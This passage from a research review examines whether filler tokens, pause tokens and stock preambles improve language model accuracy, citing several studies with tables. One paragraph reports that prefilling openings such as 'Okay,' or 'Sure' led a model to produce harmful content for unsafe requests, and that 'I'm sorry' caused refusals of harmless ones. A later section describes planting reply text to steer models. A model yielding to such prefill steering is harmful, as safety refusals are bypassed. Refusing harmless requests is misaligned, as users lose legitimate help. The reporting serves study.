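Goyal and colleagues studied language tasks instead of puzzles. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on web text with pause tokens at a random 10% of positions, but did not train it to predict the pauses. They then fine-tuned it on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses between the prompt and the answer. For comparison, they trained models with pauses in only one stage or in neither. In the table, SQuAD tests answering questions from a Wikipedia passage, Natural Questions tests recall of facts, and HellaSwag tests choosing the next sentence. The first four rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives an F1 score.

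| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only, 10 | Fine-tuning only, 50 | Pretraining only | Both stages, 10 | Both stages, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 36.4 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 27.7 | 34.8 | 32.3 |
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.8 |

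With pauses in both stages, the model gained almost 20 points on SQuAD but only one on maths, and that one point is within the spread between runs. This fits the theory fairly well. A model can examine many places in a passage at once to find an answer, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra positions let it spread its attention more finely. School maths problems depend more on sequential steps. However, SQuAD may not be a reliable guide, because a smaller model with 130 million parameters gained nothing on it.

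Goyal and colleagues put 10 or 50 full stops before the answers of a model trained without pause tokens and found no gain. They guess that ordinary pretraining leaves a model with a strong bias towards quick computation.

Pauses in front of the prompt also helped, though less (44.0 on SQuAD). This doesn't contradict the rule that empty tokens can't help with a question that comes later, because in this study every position in the prompt could attend to every other, including later ones. Chatbots don't normally work this way.

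The "fine-tuning only, 10" column is probably the closest to a stock preamble in both length and stage of training. Its changes on these five tasks range from −0.6 to +1.9 points, all smaller than or close to the spread between runs.

When Goyal and colleagues removed all the pauses from the model that had trained with them in both stages, its performance fell sharply. The lost computation could explain the drop, but so could the unfamiliar format, since the model had not been trained to do these tasks without a delay. The same problem affects any experiment that deletes preambles. A chatbot that has learned to open every reply with a courtesy might perform worse without it, even if no useful computation took place there.

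In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) got larger gains from fine-tuning alone. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model from Google, with three pauses inserted after every token. In one version, the model had to use all three pauses before answering. In the other, it could output a "don't know" token to get another pause, or answer without using all three. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy was 49.2% without pauses, 52.7% with compulsory pauses and 54.0% with optional ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 47.6%, 53.2% and 53.9%.

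Galashov and colleagues suggest that their pauses worked better than those of Goyal and colleagues because they followed every token, while the earlier pauses were rare and randomly placed. They also marked each pause in a group as first, second or third, so the network could treat them differently. The words of a preamble also differ from each other, which could give it a small advantage over a row of dots. The set-up otherwise differs greatly from a preamble. It quadruples the number of positions, and on GSM8K the model also wrote out its reasoning, so the pauses supported written steps instead of replacing them.

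In the optional version, the model requested little extra time when the next token was nearly certain, as after "didn" or "according", and more after plural nouns such as "devices" or "students". A stock preamble adds the same amount whether the question is hard or easy.

### Other explanations for the gains

*Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the benefit of pauses may come from their effect on training, rather than from computation the network does at them when it answers. In the experiment, a small transformer was trained on one number pattern and then on a second, with or without pauses in the second stage. Both versions learned the second pattern equally well. But loss on the first pattern rose to about 6 without pauses and only about 1.5 with them, because the model trained with pauses had overwritten less of what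 it knew. The test on the first pattern contained no pauses, so extra computation at answer time can't explain the difference.

They then fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on maths, with pauses between reasoning steps. Average scores were 1.7 to 6.3 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. They also tried reinforcement learning, adding pauses only when calculating each update and not when the model wrote its practice answers. Final accuracy still rose, by 1.3 points for one model and 0.4 for another.

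Two of their comparisons, both on Qwen3-1.7B, are relevant to preambles. In the first, the pauses came between the prompt and the reply, where a preamble would be. The average maths score was 50.5, against 51.4 with ordinary fine-tuning, but the code score was higher, at 66.6 against 65.2. In the second, the pauses came at step boundaries, and the model scored 53.9 on maths when it was not trained to predict them and 51.3 when it was. Developers normally train a chatbot to produce its own preambles, so a preamble resembles the version that lost the benefit.

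But a training effect can't explain every result. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, a model given pause tokens only in pretraining scored 38.4 on SQuAD, while one also given them in fine-tuning and at answer time scored 55.9. Some results could come from either a training effect or extra computation. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), pause tokens after the prompt helped a model learn a path-finding task faster, and more pauses sped up learning further, but the pauses were present in both training and testing.

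*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a third explanation. A hidden state normally has to both predict the next token and store whatever later positions will need. The paper's method adds a second step after each token, so that one step can store and the other can predict. It did better than several alternatives designed to control for its extra computation and memory, which suggests that separating the two functions matters more than the extra resources. If so, a preamble could help because its words are easy to predict. After "I'd be happy", the next word is almost certain to be "to", so predicting it should use little of the hidden state and leave more free for the question. This is speculation, since the experiments tested only steps added to separate storage from prediction.

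*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with a pause that adds no tokens to the text. At each position, a second stream of computation starts from one learned vector, uses the keys and values of the ordinary stream, and makes the prediction. This second stream adds width to the computation but no depth. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it lowered the loss from 2.8957 to 2.8673, a useful gain by the standards of pretraining.

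But training it took about 1.9 times as many operations. When Langford and colleagues used the same number of operations to train the ordinary model on more text, the version with pauses throughout did slightly worse than the ordinary model, by 0.006. Versions that added the pauses late in training stayed ahead by 0.005 to 0.009. Extra width can therefore help, but it should be compared with other uses of the same computation, and for a chatbot the obvious alternative to a ten-token preamble is ten tokens of written working.

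## The view that opening words steer what follows

The first words of a reply can affect whether the model writes out its working, and ten tokens of working help only if the model writes them. On the steering view, a preamble matters because of this effect, whatever the network computes at the preamble's token positions.

### Steering and information

Summing the first section's factorisation over every possible opening $c$ shows how a model's accuracy on a question $x$ depends on its openings:

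$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, P(\text{correct} \mid x, c)$$

Wang and colleagues provide real figures for this calculation. They gave the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark to Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sampled four replies to each. Most replies began by finishing the prompt's last sentence with a full stop, followed by either a blank line or a single line break. The researchers later prefilled the model's replies with each of these openings.

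| Opening | Share of replies | Accuracy when the model chose it | Accuracy when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop, blank line | 29% | 71.6% | 76.6% |
| Full stop, single line break | 56% | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% | |

Weighting the accuracies by the shares gives 41.5%, the model's overall score. The opening itself seems to cause most of the difference, because the forced figures are close to the natural ones. They would probably be further apart if the blank line were just more common on easy problems.

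An opening can steer a reply without carrying any information. The information in a choice of opening, in bits, is its entropy:

$$H(C) = -\sum_c p(c) \log_2 p(c)$$

A choice among eight equally likely openings carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information. If a model starts every reply with "Great question!", that opening carries none, because it is fully predictable.

A choice between phrases can therefore get around the limit on sequential steps described in the previous section. Suppose a model wrote "Certainly!" whenever it had computed that the answer was yes, and "Great question!" whenever the answer was no. Later passes could build on that one bit of information as they can on a written result.

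The choice among eight openings can carry at most three bits of information about the question. The amount is $I(C; X) = H(C) - H(C \mid X)$, where $C$ is the opening, $X$ is the question, and $H(C \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the opening once the question is known. If all eight openings are equally likely whatever the question, $I(C; X)$ is zero. Even three bits is not much, since identifying one whole number between 1 and 2,000 takes about 11.

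### Two tokens worth 36 points

The main experiments by Wang and colleagues used base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained to act as assistants. A base model only continues text, and on the web a maths problem might be followed by a bare answer, a worked solution or another problem. The opening words can therefore have a large effect on which of these the model writes. An assistant has already learned to answer the user, so its opening words should have a smaller effect.

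To find good openings, they ran a search that builds openings one token at a time and keeps the 20 most probable at each step. They stopped at two tokens. For each of the 20 survivors, they sampled 16 replies to each of 30 training problems and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most:

$$c^\star = \arg\min_{c} \frac{1}{30} \sum_{x} H\big(\hat{p}_c(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\hat{p}_c(\cdot \mid x)$ is the spread of final answers to problem $x$ after opening $c$. The method needs no answer key.

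For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was two tokens: a full stop with a blank line, then "Okay". It cut the average entropy of the answers from 1.46 bits to 0.44, meaning that the answers agreed more often. Agreement is an imperfect guide to accuracy, though. Opening with the heading "Problem" also cut the entropy, to 0.80 bits, but only 6.3% of the answers on MATH-500 were correct. Still, when the accuracy of 500 openings was tested directly, the best beat the chosen one by only 1.1 points.

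The next table gives Olmo-3-7B's accuracy in percent with no fixed opening, with the two-token cue, and after reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct answers. AMC and AIME are school competitions, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | No cue | Two-token cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
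| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |

For another base model, Qwen3-14B, the search produced "Alright" followed by a comma. That opening raised MATH-500 accuracy from 72.2% to 86.6%, compared with 86.8% after RL. For Olmo, RL still gave clearly higher accuracy on the AMC and AIME problems, so it did more there than teach the model a good first word.

Much of what RL did on MATH-500, though, was to make the cue more common. The cue's probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo. Wang and colleagues also let each version of Olmo continue openings written by the other. The base model scored 77.7% after the RL model's openings, and the RL model scored only 43.7% after the base model's. (These openings ran to two tokens past the first blank line, so some of the base model's may already have contained a wrong answer.)

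In the school problem from the first section, Olmo immediately gave a wrong answer, 1,002, when its reply opened with "Answer". When the reply opened with "Okay", it wrote 335 tokens of working and reached 1,251. The cue helps by prompting visible reasoning, and the kind of reasoning matters too. Phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of replies that opened with "Okay" and 5% of those that opened with "To", and the "To" replies scored 20 points lower.

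Longer replies don't fully explain the gain. The cue raised the average length from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced replies about twice as long as the cue's that scored lower than replies with no cue. When Wang and colleagues cut all replies off at the same number of tokens, those with the cue scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

They also tried five pairs of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Accuracy ranged from 27.0% to 42.3%, so no pair gave a real improvement over the 41.5% with no cue in that comparison. This test is close to change (c) in the first section's table, which replaces the opening's words but keeps its length. If the benefit came from having two extra positions, random tokens should have helped too. The test can't rule out a benefit from ten or a hundred positions.

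One comparison used a 64-token opening much more like a chatbot's preamble, produced for Qwen3-14B by an automated search that had access to the correct answers. It began "Alright, let's analyze the problem carefully and methodically" and continued with promises of clear steps and thorough checking. With this opening, the model scored 79.3% on MATH-500, which was higher than with no opening but seven points lower than with "Alright," alone, even though the extra 62 tokens gave it more positions to compute at. The opening came from a single run of the search, so a better long one may exist.

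### Making "Chicken" a cue

In Olmo's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay", though the word's meaning has nothing to do with checking work. Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on selected text. To test whether the association between "Okay" and reasoning traces causes the effect, Wang and colleagues edited the data and trained the model again.

They started from the checkpoint before mid-training and trained three copies on 10 billion tokens each, in the same order and with the same settings. The first copy got the original text. For the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. For the third, they also changed the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs to "Okay," in a large set of short questions and answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in percent, with each word placed after a blank line.

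| Opening word | Original data | "Okay" becomes "Chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

Given the opening "Chicken" and an expression to factorise, the first copy invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The second wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. The second copy still used the word to mean a bird or a food in the middle of ordinary sentences. When Wang and colleagues repeated the first edit on the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, "Chicken" reached 76.9%, against 18.2% for a model trained on the unedited text.

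This is strong evidence that an opening word can get its effect from the text it appeared with in training. The third column is the strongest support, because the same edit that gave "Okay" a new association also destroyed its usefulness. However, accuracy with no cue rose by almost ten points after the first edit, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with "Chicken" as an opening. Also, "Hmm" begins only 13 of about 148,600 reasoning traces, yet it worked about as well as "Okay" on the original data. A word evidently doesn't need to be a common opening to help, perhaps because the model treats words with similar uses alike.

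If stock preambles work the same way, "Great question!" should make a reply more likely to continue with whatever usually followed it in training, which could be careful explanation or agreement with a mistaken user. Neither of these studies tested this phrase.

Openings also changed whether Olmo refused a request. Starting with "I'm sorry" made it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When it opened with "Okay" and a comma, 42.4% of its replies to unsafe requests contained harmful content. The figure was 0.2% when a full stop and a blank line came before "Okay", and in the printed examples the model reasoned about the request first. "Sure" had much the same effect as "Okay" with a comma. Kainan and Zychlinski's results suggest that a model has often decided whether to refuse before it writes a word, but an opening someone else supplies can override that decision.

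Position also matters. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs of Olmo's replies to MATH-500 problems. Accuracy was 69–71% when the word opened the first or second paragraph and 23–30% when it opened the third to sixth, compared with 38% for replies without it.

To trace this in the hidden states, they compared each state in a reply with states from a sample of training documents and found the ten most similar. Inserting "Okay" always moved the reply closer to reasoning traces at first, but only the early insertions kept it there for the next 128 tokens.

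### Models that already know how to answer

Post-training removes most of the gain. With the same kind of cue, Olmo's assistant version went from 92.1% to 93.7% on MATH-500, and its reasoning version went from 96.5% to 96.4%. The post-trained Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a thinking stage, gained nothing with thinking on. But with thinking off, Qwen3-4B rose from 84.2% to 91.7% and Qwen3-14B from 87.3% to 93.5%, while their replies roughly doubled in length.

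The results with thinking off are probably the most relevant to everyday chatbots, which often answer without reasoning first. In those results the opening still makes a difference of six or seven points, seemingly because it prompts the model to write out more working. An opening can also lower accuracy. Under one prompt, the search had chosen cues for the Qwen3 base models that both used the word "To". When Wang and colleagues put these cues at the start of the post-trained models' thinking, accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points and the replies shrank to about a third of their length.

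Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied the first word of a chain of thought in three small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. These models nearly always begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and "Okay" and "Alright" lead to much longer reasoning than the other two.

The first word of a chain of thought can greatly change its length even when the text just after it stays the same, so the effect does not come only from "Okay" leading to a different second sentence, which leads to a different third, and so on. To test this, researchers took the first 200 tokens of an existing chain of thought, changed only the first token, and let the model continue. On GSM8K, changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "First" cut the remaining reasoning of the 7-billion-parameter model from 1,019 tokens to 347.

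Accuracy often changed much less, as the next table shows. It gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the swap.

| Test and new first word | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, changed to "First" | 88.6 → 86.9 | 94.8 → 94.5 | 89.0 → 85.9 |
| GSM8K, changed to "Okay" | 74.1 → 75.4 | 82.8 → 83.0 | 54.5 → 56.3 |
| MATH-500, changed to "First" | 78.5 → 77.3 | 88.6 → 87.8 | 81.4 → 81.1 |
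| MATH-500, changed to "Okay" | 62.8 → 70.9 | 71.3 → 79.9 | 53.4 → 66.8 |

The last row is the exception, because switching to "Okay" on these harder problems raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points, and by up to 19.5 points when Liu and colleagues held only the first 50 tokens fixed. The remaining reasoning on MATH-500 grew from fewer than 300 tokens to between 1,100 and 2,300, so the models had far more room to find mistakes. On GSM8K, much of the extra text probably rechecked answers that were already right.

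How does one word keep its influence for so long? Its key and value stay in the KV cache, where every later position can attend to them. Liu and colleagues compared the model's predictions at each position $t$ after "First", $p_t$, with those after "Okay", $q_t$, holding the rest of the text fixed. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

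$$J_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, m_t), \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t + q_t)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how badly one distribution predicts another. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69–82% of the total divergence. At most of the other positions, the first word made little difference to what came next.

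They then stopped the sensitive positions from attending to the first token. On the two maths tests, this closed 51–96% of the gap in length between reasoning that began with "First" and reasoning that began with "Okay". Blocking every third position closed less of the gap, despite affecting more positions. On programming problems, targeted blocking had no consistent advantage. The first word therefore sets the reasoning's initial direction, and the model also uses it at certain points much later. But these experiments don't show that models attend to "Great question!" as they do to "Okay".

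### Training on "Certainly!"

Developers who fine-tune models commonly strip phrases like "Certainly! Here's the answer" from the training examples. In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) tested whether keeping them might help. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to testing an ordinary preamble. One of their five phrases for maths was "Certainly! Here's a clear and logically structured explanation with deep reasoning."

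They fine-tuned three small models, also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 1,000 GSM8K problems and added a phrase to none, a quarter, half or all of the examples. In separate runs, they did the same with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Examples with a phrase | GSM8K, 8B | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 1.5B | TruthfulQA choice, 8B | TruthfulQA choice, 7B | TruthfulQA choice, 1.5B |
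|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.67 | 87.67 | 55.00 | 56.5 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 25% | 69.33 | 89.00 | 52.67 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 70.00 | 88.33 | 55.00 | 53.0 | 37.5 | 28.0 |
| 100% | 72.33 | 88.00 | 51.67 | 47.5 | 39.0 | 23.5 |

The main result is that the 8B model gained almost seven points on GSM8K. The 7B model barely changed, and the 1.5B model lost about three points when every example had a phrase. The 8B model scored 70.33% with a second set of phrases that added "revised" or a similar word, such as "Certainly! Here's a revised, well-reasoned...". On MATH-500, the 8B model did slightly worse with phrases than without.

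The GSM8K test had only 300 questions. Treating the two scores as independent samples, the gain in standard errors is

$$\frac{0.7233 - 0.6567}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.7233 \times 0.2767}{300} + \dfrac{0.6567 \times 0.3433}{300}}} \approx 1.8$$

That is just below the usual threshold of about two standard errors, and it is the largest of nine comparisons, so chance could easily have produced it. If both versions answered the same 300 questions, a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive. The losses on multiple-choice TruthfulQA deserve at least as much weight. The 8B model's nine-point drop on 200 questions is also about 1.8 standard errors, and all nine scores with phrases are lower than the score without them.

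A more basic problem is where the phrases went. Tomar and colleagues introduce them as openings of replies, but their formula for a training example is

$$\tilde{x}_i = s_i \,\|\, x_i$$

where $s_i$ is the phrase, $x_i$ is the question and $\|$ means "followed by". The target reply stays the same. On this description, "Certainly!" comes before the question, where it can neither do hidden work on the question nor act as the first words of the answer.

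Their own measurements of training loss also suggest that the models never learned to expect the phrases. For maths, the average loss on the word "Certainly" was 12.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 300,000 if they used natural logarithms, as is standard. Four of the five phrases begin with "Certainly", so a model that had learned to produce them would give the word a probability near 80%.

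Tomar and colleagues argue that a high loss makes these words powerful, because surprising tokens cause larger updates to the model. That could be true, but it would be an effect on training, like the one Kim and colleagues proposed for pause tokens. It wouldn't show that a chatbot's "Certainly!" improves the answer that follows.

### When a model goes back on its opening

Opening words have a limited effect on what follows, even when they are plainly part of the reply. For *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues collected 1,527 harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. Then they wrote the beginning of a reply that argued for the opposite choice and let the model continue.

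When the planted text imitated the model's private thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer in 48.6% of cases. In one example, the planted thoughts praised the scale and polish of blockbuster games, but the model still favoured indie games. It often returned to its usual answer without noticing that the text was planted, even when the experimenters asked afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its words.

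Openings of about 25 words planted directly in the visible reply steered the answer more strongly. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the words as not its own but still followed them in 28% of cases, and it returned to its usual answer without identifying them in 12%. It identified at most about 35% of opposing openings of any kind, so it can have both identified these openings and returned to its usual answer in at most about 7% of cases. In total, it returned to its usual answer in at most about a fifth of cases.

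How often a model resists a planted opening depends mainly on whether the opening contradicts its usual answer. For the eight models in the main test, the odds that the final answer went against the planted text were 6.5 to 32 times higher when that text opposed the model's usual answer than when it supported it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues didn't test neutral courtesies. "I'd be happy to help" favors no particular answer, so it gives the model nothing to retract, but it is also unlikely to change the model's answer.

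These results complicate any experiment that swaps a chatbot's preamble by prefilling, because the model might react to the words themselves or to signs that it didn't write them. Rewriting planted thoughts in another model's style made Anthropic's models much better at spotting them, but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted them. A sensible precaution is to use openings that the model sometimes writes without prefilling, and to compare the forced replies with natural ones that begin the same way, as in the table for Olmo's line breaks. Forcing Olmo to begin with "Okay" without the blank line raised its accuracy to 74.9%, even though that opening ranked only 542nd among its likely first tokens.

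## Whether current models gain from tokens that say nothing

Of the three views, only the one about extra computation predicts that a row of dots between a question and its answer will help a model answer some questions. Researchers have tested this since 2023, and the results have changed as models have improved.

### No gain in 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning helps because of its content or because it gives the model more tokens to work with. They sampled 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. Then they replaced the reasoning with strings of "..." tokens, ranging from zero to the length of the longest chain in steps of five tokens. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight tests. It fell slightly on TruthfulQA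 and on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, perhaps because long runs of dots were rare in the model's training data.

Real reasoning raised accuracy by less than five points on six of these tests and lowered it on a seventh, so there was little reason to expect dots to help on most of them. The informative test is AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 28% to 43% and dots did not change it.

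Even in the baseline, with no dots, the model would have had around thirty tokens of fixed wording between the question and its answer. In the prompt Lanham and colleagues print, the reply opens with "Let's think step by step", and a second request for the single most likely answer follows the reasoning. If a short stock phrase gives a model all the extra computation it can use, this experiment would not have detected the benefit.

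A smaller set of experiments that year had models write the filler themselves, for example by counting or reciting the alphabet before they answered. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing. GPT-4 gained about ten points on GSM8K but showed no clear trend on three other kinds of maths problem.

### Counting to 300

In December 2025, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* gave the first broad evidence of a gain. The tests needed problems that a model could sometimes solve at once but had not memorised. Well-known competition problems were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% on them without any reasoning and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which strongly suggests that it had seen the answers. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 easier or more obscure problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest,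 and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school competitions. One is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105). A second set was computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99.

On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when it had to answer immediately and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. The p-value, meaning the probability of so large a difference if filler had no effect, was about 4 in 10 million. That looks surprisingly small for a six-point gain on 907 problems. Treating the two scores as independent samples would put the gain at only 2.5 standard errors. But both scores come from the same problems, so Greenblatt compared them problem by problem:

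$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $d$ is 1 if filler turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse and 0 if nothing changed. $\bar d$ and $s_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of $d$ over the $n$ problems. Most problems score 0, which keeps $s_d$ small. If the model answered each problem once per condition, the reported p-value implies that filler changed the outcome on about one problem in eight, correcting roughly 80 wrong answers and making roughly 30 right answers wrong.

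The next table gives accuracy in percent for different lengths of filler. GPT-4.1 is there as an example of a model that gains nothing.

| Filler counts up to | Opus 4.5, competition | Opus 4.5, arithmetic | GPT-4.1, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2 | 46.8 | 15.8 |
| 30 | 49.0 | 56.5 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 58.7 | 14.3 |
| 300 | 51.0 | 57.5 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 11.0 |
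| 3,000 | 50.2 | | |

For Opus 4.5, counting to 30 produced 60% of the largest gain on the competition problems and over 80% of the largest gain on arithmetic. This gives some support to the idea that a short preamble could help. But counting to 30 probably takes about 60 tokens, several times as many as "Great question! I'd be happy to help", and Greenblatt tested nothing shorter.

The choice of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5. It scored 50% on the competition problems with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum", a mock-Latin placeholder text.

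For this model, the gain comes from the filler tokens rather than from how the prompt describes them. The original prompt described the filler as extra space to process the problem, and a reader of the post objected that this hint alone might make the model treat the problem more seriously. Greenblatt tested this by varying the wording. The score was 51.1% with the original description, 51.1% with the numbers described as "distractor tokens", and 50.4% with no explanation. When Greenblatt promised filler in the prompt but didn't include it, the score was 45.8%, barely above the baseline.

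Only some models benefited. The table shows the change in percentage points for ten of the 17 models that Greenblatt tested with filler. The filler was a count to 300 for the competition problems and to 100 for arithmetic.

| Model | Competition | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +7.0 | +8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.3 | +6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
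| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6.7 | +13.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | −21.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +2.2 | +1.3 |

The larger Claude and Gemini models gained clearly on the competition problems, while the small Claude models and nearly all the OpenAI models did not. The gains for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 barely pass the usual significance test, and with 17 models, about one such result would turn up by chance. DeepSeek V3's gain may well be real, since Brauer and colleagues later found that filler raised the accuracy of both DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on other tasks. GPT-4 gained nothing on either set, so its ten-point gain on GSM8K in 2023 doesn't seem to reflect a general ability.

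Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, but rose by 15 points when Greenblatt repeated the problem instead. The model could evidently use extra tokens on these problems, so something about the counting must have interfered. Perhaps numbers are a poor filler for arithmetic problems, but Greenblatt doesn't explain the drop.

The pattern across models broadly fits the null results of 2023, because the models of that time were weaker than most of those that gain. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, already did better when the problem was repeated several times, though no one noticed at the time. It is less clear what the models use the tokens for. Greenblatt points out that filler might help only with the arithmetic inside each problem. That would raise scores on word problems too, if immediate answers usually fail because of arithmetic errors.

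### Thirteen models and 17 kinds of filler

Greenblatt put the filler in the user's message, but a stock preamble is part of the reply. Baherwani and colleagues moved the filler into the reply, between the question and the word "Answer:", and showed each model ten solved examples in the same form. They tested 13 models on 1,000 arithmetic problems modelled on Greenblatt's and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, which take about 200 tokens. The table gives percent accuracy for five of the models, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

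| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 (+11.2) | 71.8 | 81.8 (+10.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 (+10.7) | 96.0 | 97.0 (+1.0) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 (−1.8) | 70.6 | 77.9 (+7.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 (+3.0) | 33.2 | 30.9 (−2.3) |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 (+1.5) | 42.2 | 39.2 (−3.0) |

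The gain for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic is almost the same as Greenblatt's 11.9 points, which gives some support to both results. The small changes in the last two rows are less reliable. Baherwani and colleagues describe the margins beside each score as 95% confidence intervals, but for 1,000 problems those margins are the size of one standard error, about half as wide as a 95% interval would be. Changes of two or three points in either direction could easily be noise.

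All seven models with downloadable weights failed to gain on arithmetic, where their changes ran from −2.9 to +1.5 points, but four of them gained between 3.1 and 7.3 points on multiplication. This may be because multiplication is easier to split into parts. Long multiplication of two four-digit numbers starts with 16 single-digit products that don't depend on each other, so a model could compute them in parallel at the extra positions. In nested arithmetic, each operation often needs the result of the one inside it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest instead that filler helps only if a model can already solve a fair share of the problems. That probably doesn't explain everything, because in their own results DeepSeek V3.2 started higher on arithmetic (34.5%) than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (31.5%), yet Sonnet gained 8.7 points and DeepSeek gained nothing.

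They also compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, digits of pi, fruits, American states, random tokens and the word "pause". Almost all of them helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt its performance, though random tokens helped only on arithmetic. Qwen3-235B's results depended much more on the choice of filler. Digits of pi and random numbers lowered its multiplication score when the prompt had no solved examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten. In general, the fillers that hurt its performance most without examples helped most when examples were included.

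The averages over all 17 kinds show the same pattern. At the three filler lengths tested, the average change for Qwen3-235B was between −2.3 and +0.9 points without examples and between +1.6 and +3.0 with two. The model may learn from the examples how to use the filler, or only that it can safely follow the filler with a bare answer. Either way, most of the positive results in this literature come from prompts that first show the model several correct answers preceded by filler, and few chatbot users write prompts like that.

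In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the filler. In a further test with Opus 4.5, they also let the model write it, which is closer to how a preamble arises. With the word "pause" as filler, multiplication accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.7% when the researchers supplied it and to 82.0% when the model wrote it. Arithmetic accuracy rose from 45.8% to 52.5% and 53.5%, respectively. The model evidently does no worse when it writes the empty words than when it reads them. As in Greenblatt's check, it made no difference whether the prompt mentioned the filler. Placing the same words before the question changed the two scores by only +1.6 and −1.6 points.

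### The 30 points of Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain in the study, going from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues warn that this figure may come from how they chose which replies to count.

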